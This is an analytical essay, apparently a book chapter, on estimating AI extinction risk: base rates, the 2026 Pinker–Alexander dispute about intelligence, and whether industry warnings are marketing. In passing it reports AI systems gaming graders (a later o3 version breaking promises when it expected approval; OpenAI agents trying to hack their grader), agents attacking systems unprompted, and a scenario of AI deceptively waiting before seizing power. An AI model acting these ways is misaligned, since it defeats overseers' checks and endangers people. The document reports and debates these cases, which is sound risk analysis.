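Can the past provide a probability? The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. None has caused human extinction. Laplace's rule of succession, applied earlier to evolution, puts the chance that the next one will at

(0 + 1) / (24 + 2) = 1/26 ≈ 4%

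The only extinction in this calculation is the 1 that Laplace's rule adds, so the result isn't the historical finding it appears to be. In effect, the rule starts with two imaginary technologies, one that killed everyone and one that didn't. Another standard version adds half of each, which gives 0.5/25, or 2%. Someone who initially thought that about one technology in a thousand would be fatal might add one imaginary extinction and 999 survivals. Her estimate would then be 1/1,024, almost the same as before.

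If each technology in the 24 real cases had carried a 20% risk, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 0.5%, so a risk that high is hard to believe. But the chance would have been 38% with a 4% risk and 98% with a 0.1% risk, so survival is only about 2.6 times as likely at the lower of these two risks. Even that ratio may overstate the evidence for the lower risk because, as with failed prophecies of doom, nobody could have survived to record a different result.

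The answer also depends on what counts as one case. Barnett's approach was to gather every relevant case, but electricity could be one technology or dozens. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff faced this problem in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities.) Using the half-and-half version of the rule, he considered both individual inventions that had once seemed threatening and broad categories of them. His estimates of the chance of extinction ran from 0.61%, which the formula gives for about 80 harmless cases, to 6.33%, which it gives for about seven.

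He then tried several quite different reference classes, with these results for a period of fifty years:

| Reference class | What he estimated | Weighted average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Human extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |
| AI systems so far | A system killing everyone | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
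| The arrival of a far more capable species | Extinction of other species | 6.7% | 67% |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 1,200. Even within the last row, using a geometric average lowers the figure from 6.7% to 0.5%. Combining the results in different ways, Freitas-Groff got probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concluded that the classes justify concern but that most of them don't make doom more likely than not. The classes suggested a higher probability, 5% to 60%, of AI taking control of the resources people use now, which could also be an existential catastrophe.

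Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with its own favourite reference class. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate of the risk. That is probably its best use. Anyone who reaches a high estimate this way is relying mostly on what humans did to other animals.

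Narayanan and Kapoor think comparing AI with past cases can't produce a probability of catastrophe reliable enough for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that insurers can use past car accidents because future ones will happen in much the same way, whereas animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. They do use past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread. This is consistent, because firms can adopt AI much as they adopted electricity even if it fails in different ways. But if they are right, past cases can't be used to show that the probability of catastrophe is low either.

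*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that estimates start from a base rate of zero, because humans have never gone extinct. But nobody should start at exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever convince them of the danger.

### "But AI is different"

Sceptics who offer a base rate often hear that superintelligence would be unlike anything in the historical record. *But AI is different*, another forum post, gives examples of this exchange. If someone suggests that we could perhaps control AIs because masters controlled enslaved people for millennia, the reply is that enslaved people had human goals and limited power. Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly maximise anything, so perhaps AI won't either, but the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find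 something to maximise. According to the post, any comparison can be "dissolved by positing a future system of sufficient magnitude". If no observation could count against the claim that AI is different, people who agree on all the facts can keep disagreeing about the risk indefinitely.

This is a good objection to the bare claim, but sometimes a case really is different. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula, because we know the injury will probably keep him at home. "He seems different this week" would not be a good enough reason to ignore it. Meehl also found that experts rarely outperformed simple formulas, so exceptions like the broken leg should be uncommon.

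People who want to take AI out of the class of ordinary technologies therefore need to say what corresponds to the broken leg. When earlier technologies went wrong, people could switch them off, repair them or stop using them. A reasonable candidate is that an AI that makes plans might try to prevent this. That mechanism justifies setting aside the 24 technologies when the question is whether people will keep control. It doesn't show that they will lose it, because a technology can fall outside a safe class without being dangerous.

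The mechanism also has little to do with how quickly a hospital buys software. One reader of the post similarly thought that the history of technology is good evidence about how fast AI will spread but weak evidence about whether it could take over all mental work. Electricity and television didn't take over mental work, but there was never a clear way they could have.

A stated mechanism can also turn out to be wrong, which answers part of the complaint. The post gives AI that speeds up its own improvement as its third example and says current systems show no sign of this. METR's investigation of Anthropic has since suggested otherwise. If the investigation had found no acceleration, that would have counted against the people who expected it.

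The post also argues that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable. This is a good reason for modesty, but it applies to the prediction of "over decades" as much as to the prediction that "everyone dies".

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exams as a measure of AI progress. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but that was little evidence of whether it could practise law. They would rather see AI tested on realistic professional work.

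The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes much closer to that. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, managed about 21% each. The best agent's odds of success rose about 27-fold in thirteen months.

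Anyone who expected AI to improve slowly at real work was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards that view in 2025, when they described a persistent gap between what agents can sometimes do and what they can do reliably. But their main prediction is about adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they wrote that AI's effects would be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They added that a sudden breakthrough shouldn't make readers more sceptical of their view.

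The index can't test that prediction, because it doesn't measure how many clients give such projects to an AI. Other figures do bear on adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still cited average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment in jobs that had looked vulnerable. These figures fit the comparison with electricity so far, though the November result is too recent to have affected them.

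Some organisations have adopted AI quickly, however. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric power, while Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year. Hospitals may well adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electricity, but a superintelligence would probably appear first at a company like Anthropic.

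## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, 2026: one dispute about intelligence and manners

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about speed. In the autumn of 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the project's *AI 2027* scenario, argued about the more basic question of whether it makes sense to speak of a machine far more intelligent than people.

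The dispute began on 20 September, when Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate for money. Alexander wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. He also accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks, such as the claim that people worried about superintelligence could not be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles".

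Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He said he would "delope", as a duellist does by firing into the ground. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and denied ever having called him names. But he still considered most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns our bodies into paperclips.

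Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, taking Pinker's arguments in turn and calling his public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker (2026) published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. By the end of that week, Pinker had also discussed the subject on a podcast, which Shermer (2026) released as *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, and the writer Hollis Robbins (2026) had published *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, written in the novelist's voice, which has Pinker ahead by two and a half points to one.

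### Smarter at what?

Pinker's main argument is that people who worry about superintelligence treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and ends in "perfect omniscience". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He was blunter in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023), where he called general intelligence "incoherent" and predicted that we will probably always have devices that beat people at some challenges but not others. Cegłowski made a looser version of the same complaint in 2016.

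A superintelligence only has to exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so the warning doesn't depend on omniscience. A system could meet that standard with a thousand unrelated mechanisms.

Alexander says his argument is simple. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass us. Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified assuming that intelligence comes in amounts. He quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and notes that two AI researchers who collected experts' definitions found about seventy.

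But we can often rank things without measuring an amount of anything. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and diamond comes top although the scale has no unit of hardness. If GPT-6 does better than GPT-3 at every task we care about, it is the more capable system, whatever intelligence turns out to be. But if each of two minds is better at some tasks, their ranking depends on which tasks count. New Savanna's *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) highlights computer scientist John McCarthy's old definition of intelligence, roughly the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment. On that definition, intelligence is a relation between a system and its environment, so a system could do very well in one environment and very badly in another.

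We also can't tell from a ranking where a series will end. Scores of 50, 75, 87.5 and so on rise for ever without reaching 100. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to put the plateau at any particular point, such as just below human ability. He is right, but that doesn't show that models will surpass people at everything. Models have already passed most people, and sometimes all people, at particular tasks, which is stronger support for his case.

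Pinker's 2023 description of the technology, "some challenges and not others," still fits. In the month when an AI helped prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed at more than half of the freelance projects. But the description also fit a year earlier, when the best agent failed at 97.5% of them, so it doesn't show how fast the set of challenges AI can't meet is shrinking.

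### What a general factor can and can't do

Alexander's evidence that abilities rise together comes partly from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander points out that Pinker has written about *g* himself. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. Alexander says the pattern also appears in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training in those skills.

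None of this requires a single substance called intelligence. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many small mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Suppose a mind has *N* independent mechanisms, all equally variable, and each test draws on a random fraction *p* of them. Two tests then share about *p*²*N* mechanisms out of the *pN* that each one uses, so the correlation between scores on the two tests is

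p²N / pN = p

If every test uses half of a mind's mechanisms, any two tests will correlate at about 0.5. So a mind can be a bundle of mechanisms, as Pinker says, and still have abilities that rise and fall together, as Alexander says.

The correlation between AI models' scores on different tasks doesn't by itself show that one general ability underlies them. Children's height and vocabulary rise together between the ages of two and ten, but learning words doesn't make a child taller. Later models have more data, more computing power and better training than earlier ones, so nearly all their scores would go up even if each skill improved independently. Alexander's remark about untrained skills matters more than the correlation, because it suggests that something carries over from one task to another. A stricter test would compare models built with the same computing power, just as psychologists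 compare children of the same age.

Even a very strong general factor would be weak evidence about power over the world. Psychologists find *g* by comparing scores on tests, which don't measure things like control of an army. The people with the highest scores don't generally run governments, and chimpanzees, as Carlsmith observed, are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled them. Alexander mentions that animal intelligence may be a simple function of the number of neurons. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though far fewer in the cortex, and people decide where it can live. To turn ability into power, a system also needs information, money, machinery and people's cooperation. The break-ins on Zero Energy are better evidence that AI can get some of these than any correlation between skill at writing sonnets and skill at translation.

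Extra intelligence may also bring less and less. An article making that case led to an email discussion with Pinker, which Hanania published as *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. Weather forecasting is a good example of how it could happen. Suppose a small error in today's measurements doubles every two days. Measurements ten times as accurate then extend a useful forecast by

2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 days

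and the next tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6. A brilliant forecaster can make better use of the measurements, but she can't reason her way to data that nobody has collected. Here Pinker's claim about knowledge is plainly correct. How much it reassures us depends on how many of the routes to power resemble weather forecasting.

### From three trophies to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 couldn't give the number of trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who hosted the argument that followed, recalls in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker, by Alexander's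 account, guessed that they wouldn't.

GPT-4 could count the trophies. By his October letter, Alexander could add that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Vitalik Buterin points out in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI had gone from chatbots to this proof in only two years.

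These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models are stuck with the limitations critics noticed in 2022. They don't bear on Pinker's claim about knowledge, because mathematics doesn't require experiments. Everything needed for a proof follows from the axioms, and a computer can immediately check whether a step is valid. But finding out what a drug does to the liver requires physical experiments, and a model would have to wait for their results.

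Many tasks fall between a proof and a drug trial. A model attacking a computer network learns about it by experiment, but each experiment may take seconds. The same is true of writing software and, to some extent, of working out which message persuades people. As Luuk's simulations suggested, the need for observation slows digital work much less than physical work, so it would do little to stop a machine from stealing money or copying itself to another server.

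### Lust for power, electricity and despair

Pinker has other arguments besides the one about intelligence. In the 2022 debate he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers quoted in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had overlooked instrumental convergence, which could lead a machine to seek power without enjoying it. A machine doesn't need the lust, as they say, but Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire for power, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is over whether a machine will in fact pursue power that is useful to it, and the published arguments on that question are thin, as Thorstad found.

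According to Robbins, Alexander answers that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. The later version of o3, which broke its promises when it expected the grader to approve, is a modest example. Its goal was a good mark, and domination was no part of it.

Robbins also reports that Pinker regards AI's dependence on chips that people make and electricity that people generate as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. Pinker's November essay quotes the *AI 2027* ending in which this happens. The AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", makes everyone rich, covers the land with factories and only then kills people. Such an AI would have a reason to wait until it no longer depended on people, so its dependence wouldn't make it harmless. Dependence still seems to offer real but temporary protection, because waiting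 would take years, during which the AI's makers could discover its intentions, and because running power stations and chip factories without people is much harder than writing code.

The subtitle of his September letter adds that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He made this argument at more length in his 2018 book. *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* quotes the passage, which cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looked so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". The quoted figure doesn't show how many of the other respondents agreed, and gloomy people may hold both opinions because they are gloomy. The critic replies that writers on these risks do think about morale, and that he himself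 offers reasons for hope.

Fear of AI has certainly spurred some people to act. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He later asked the mathematician Timothy Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he accepted because he didn't know how worried to be. Two mathematicians are too few to show how people generally respond to warnings about AI, and a warning can be true even if it depresses everyone who hears it.

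### Whose forecasts failed?

Alexander lists doubts that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, as successive models came out. In 2023, Pinker said that the AI of the time couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". AI did improve exponentially on at least one important measure, the length of the software tasks that a model can complete.

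Pinker's mistakes count against his view of AI, but less than they would if they were independent. Suppose a person with a sound view of AI would make a mistake like this 30% of the time, and a person with an unsound view 70% of the time. One mistake then has a likelihood ratio of 3/7, which turns even odds that his view is sound into a probability of 30%. Three independent mistakes would lower it to about 7%. Because Pinker's all came from the same belief about language models, the probability on these made-up figures is closer to 30%.

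Pinker's failed forecasts are a good reason to discount his judgement of what language models will soon be able to do, but almost no reason to discount his views on motives or power stations. It isn't even clear that they refute his theory of intelligence, because "good at some problems but not others" never implied that models would keep failing to count trophies. But if the theory is compatible with those failures, it is useless for forecasting.

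People on the other side have made bad predictions too. New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes Aaronson's admission that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought the idea that human-level AI would arrive once computers were fast enough was one of the stupidest he'd ever heard. He and Pinker had made the same kind of mistake, but Aaronson changed his mind sooner. Alexander did better about the trophies and deserves credit for it, but predicting that a model will learn to add is little preparation for predicting whether AI will end the world.

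In November Pinker turned the method on Alexander. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an AI that kills nearly everyone with a dozen biological weapons. Pinker observes that 2027 is "about six weeks from now" and was the authors' "modal (most likely) year", although he adds that their medians were "somewhat longer". That year was their modal date for the arrival of AGI, but readers could easily conclude that Alexander had predicted extinction for 2027. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, and the scenario has another ending in which humanity survives.

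The difference between a mode and a median matters here. Forecasters might give AGI a 7% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, with the rest later or never. Their most likely year, the mode, is 2027, but their median is 2030, when the total first passes one half. If 2027 went by without AGI, they would have missed on something they gave less than one chance in five, which would be only weak evidence against them.

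Pinker has some excuse, because *AI 2027* is named after a year that wasn't its authors' median forecast. A date in a title attracts more attention than a probability distribution, and people who benefit from that attention can't complain much when readers remember the date. Pinker's mistake may also embarrass Alexander less than Pinker intended. In its November update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier, and it again expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027.

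### "Moods with decimal points"

Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points".

It's a good line, and partly true. No calculation supports 25% over 30%, and Freitas-Groff, working carefully from past cases, could get anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Extinction will happen once or not at all, so nobody can check such figures against a run of results. In the same essay, Pinker remarks that Alexander's figure makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and links to a betting market. The comparison is funny because the market's number means something, since people have staked money on it and some of them will be paid in 2028.

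Bets on extinction are possible, but they don't work very well. The sceptic has to pay first, and the worried party pays him back if the world survives. Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017, taking $100 immediately and promising $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. That amounts to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Somebody might accept those terms because he wanted the money, so accepting them doesn't prove that he expects to die.

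The best defence of giving a rough number is that people who refuse to give one still have to decide what to do. Gowers argues that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, so the work would surely be worth doing. That figure is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of a 5% risk, the figure is about 400,000. Because Gowers wrote down a number, we can see that the two readings differ by a factor of twenty.

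Pinker's word "preposterous" is too vague to check. It could mean a chance of one in a hundred, which is an expected loss of 81 million lives, or one in a million, which is an expected loss of about 8,000. These call for entirely different policies, and Pinker's letter doesn't make clear which he means. If he dislikes Alexander's false precision, he could give a range, as Carlsmith did.

Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, thinks that anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is "totally crazy". That seems reasonable, but being unsure which estimate is right doesn't justify using the lowest. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30% should act on a risk of about 15%.

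### Pistols and good manners

Alexander agreed with Pinker that live debates are a bad way to find the truth. He said he had proposed one because California law doesn't allow duels, and because he wanted to read Pinker's own words back to him on stage and watch him squirm. Pinker called debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", since they reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward the best insult. In the only one he had done, an opponent opened by calling his hair effeminate, though Pinker's side won.

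Readers may well prefer Pinker's charming manner in September 2026, but he hasn't always written like this. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that discussions of the danger had lost touch with every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination", and that the people involved had "jumped the shark". His tone strengthened neither that earlier case, against long chains of dubious assumptions, nor his 2026 case about intelligence. According to Robbins, he later called concern about the suffering of AI systems "depraved".

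Alexander has changed as well. Stafforini's *Steven Pinker* quotes an older essay in which Alexander made fun of people who had lost all respect for Pinker over AI. He wrote that Pinker wasn't their father or their youth pastor but "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas", and that they should judge the ideas. That was better advice than anything in the 2026 letter about honour. The charge that Pinker passed on personal attacks might be entirely fair, and readers can look up the posts, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

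Robbins's Rand complains that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man". Whether or not they are right, someone who believes AI has a one in four chance of killing his family will tend to sound frightened, and someone who thinks the idea is preposterous will tend to sound calm.

### How far they agree

The two men agree about more than their letters suggest. Pinker says they agree on almost everything, including the value of rationality and of doing good effectively. Neither thinks AI is safe. Robbins adds that both want governments to regulate it rather than ban it.

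The last point needs qualifying, because Robbins also reports that Alexander wants limits on computing power and sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, though he opposes a strategy built mainly on persuading people to leave AI companies. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they do. Alexander could accept that for the AI we have now. It would deter companies from causing accidents, but nobody could collect damages for the event that worries him most.

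## Are the warnings marketing? The argument from motive in autumn 2026

Alexander challenged Pinker twelve days after a resignation put human extinction on the evening news. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

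Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed within hours. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprinted, he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he later explained that he considers today's models low risk but fears future ones that repeatedly improve themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

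Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, then tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

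1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

### The case for suspicion

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for the British magazine Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complained that hardly anyone had asked where the warnings came from. He thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand. On this view, a warning that the invention might kill everyone flatters its inventors, because it implies that only geniuses could have made something so dangerous.

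Others suspect a more direct benefit, that describing AI as capable of exterminating humanity helps persuade companies it can handle work such as invoicing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious, since the warnings came as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign in their headline experiments that such warnings distract readers from existing harms, but an executive might still hope they would.

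The most popular version of the argument alleges regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million, so the larger company might welcome the rule. A slowdown could also keep the leading companies ahead. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

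The argument from motive doesn't require anyone to lie. Ball suspects that the technologists now believe their own myth. A company can also hire people who are sincerely afraid and then benefit from their fear. This version of the argument is harder to refute than a claim of conspiracy, and any good reply has to address it.

### Are people without a stake as worried?

Alexander (2026) replied to the cynics on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, arguing that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

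His main evidence about outsiders is a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

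The previous round shows how much such figures depend on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that used several versions of the extinction question. For the version closest to the phrase above, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across the versions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%. The majority in 2024 may therefore partly reflect the choice of question rather than growing alarm.

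The question also differs from Hubinger's claim in that it covers disempowerment as well as death and sets no deadline, except in one version that allows a hundred years. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 1% in the first decade. Many researchers probably expect the danger to come early, but the survey doesn't show that they are as worried as Hubinger about the next ten years, so "just as concerned" is an overstatement.

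Then there is the problem of who answered. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, reached 18,459 working email addresses in 2023 and got a response rate of 15%. If worried researchers were *k* times as likely to reply as the others, and a share *q* of those who replied were worried, the true share is

q / (q + k(1 − q))

In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the results, Paul Christiano considered a case where 40% of respondents are worried and worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others. The true share would then be about 18%. He thought a threefold difference implausibly large, because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI and didn't mention danger. By the same calculation, worried researchers would have to be nineteen times as likely to reply for a reported 50% to reflect a true share of 5%.

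Strong self-selection does happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard about the danger. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%. The surveyed researchers' much lower answers suggest that the survey didn't attract only people like those attendees, though the two groups differ in other ways too.

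Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed its question and to the surveyors' links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity. The objection to those links is another argument from motive, but the one about framing is more useful, and AI Impacts accepts part of it in its *FAQ*. It found that small changes in wording affect the answers, so it asks the same thing in several ways and reports the differences.

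Alexander also names individuals. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander and others, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. These people have read the same arguments and often know each other, so they aren't independent of one another, but they were not protecting a salary.

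The AI companies also didn't invent the story, though they gave it a much larger audience. Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### What Amodei said in 2013

Alexander's evidence about Amodei is good. On 27 October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others who were worried about superintelligence. The record of that debate is 62 pages long. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped rival organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

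A fear expressed in 2013 is unlikely to have been faked to sell shares in 2026, but an old belief can become commercially useful. Amodei's policy has also changed, even if his fear hasn't. He now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, and he began to call for a slower pace when his own company was ahead. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. This argument is reasonable, but it also suits his company. People can assess it by asking what safety researchers have learned from recent models that they couldn't have learned from GPT-4.

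### Would anyone sell a product this way?

Companies with dangerous products usually play down the danger, as cigarette makers did for decades. Later events somewhat support Alexander's third reply, that a plot to advertise the danger would be foolish. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the warnings. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes a 9 September poll in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. The pollster is aligned with the Democrats, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

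Foolishness is weak evidence by itself, because companies do foolish things. Some dangers also help sell a product. An AI that finds flaws in any software is frightening, but a bank's security team will want it. Hubinger, however, said that his company doesn't know how to make a superintelligence safe. Admitting that defect probably wouldn't attract customers, though it might attract investors if they heard only that superintelligence was coming soon.

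### What a motive can show

A motive affects how much weight to give to someone's word. Suppose an honest company would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of four, which raises a 10% probability of danger to about 31%. Now suppose there is a chance *m* that the company would warn in any case, because warnings pay. The ratio becomes

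(m + 0.8(1 − m)) / (m + 0.2(1 − m))

If *m* is one half, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 14%. If *m* is 1, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. On these assumptions, it never falls below 10%. Proof that every corporate warning was pure advertising would therefore return us to the estimate we had before hearing them, without giving us any reason to think AI safe.

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is testimony of this kind. He gave no calculation, so readers have to rely on his judgement and can fairly ask what might bias it. Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research is different, because METR investigated it. The attack by OpenAI's agents is also different, because it happened regardless of what Amodei hoped to gain by writing about it.

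Reassurances deserve the same suspicion as warnings. An AI company that expects strict rules has every reason to call its product harmless, whether or not it is. Alexander remarks in brackets that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, though Alexander rejects this kind of argument in the rest of the essay. LeCun was dismissing these fears long before he had that company, so the defence that works for Amodei also works for him.

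Some sceptics reject the warnings without questioning anyone's motives. Franzen argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. He assumes that intelligence brings good values, contrary to the orthogonality thesis. He discloses that he once worked in communications for a self-driving car company, but readers can see this gap in his argument without knowing that.

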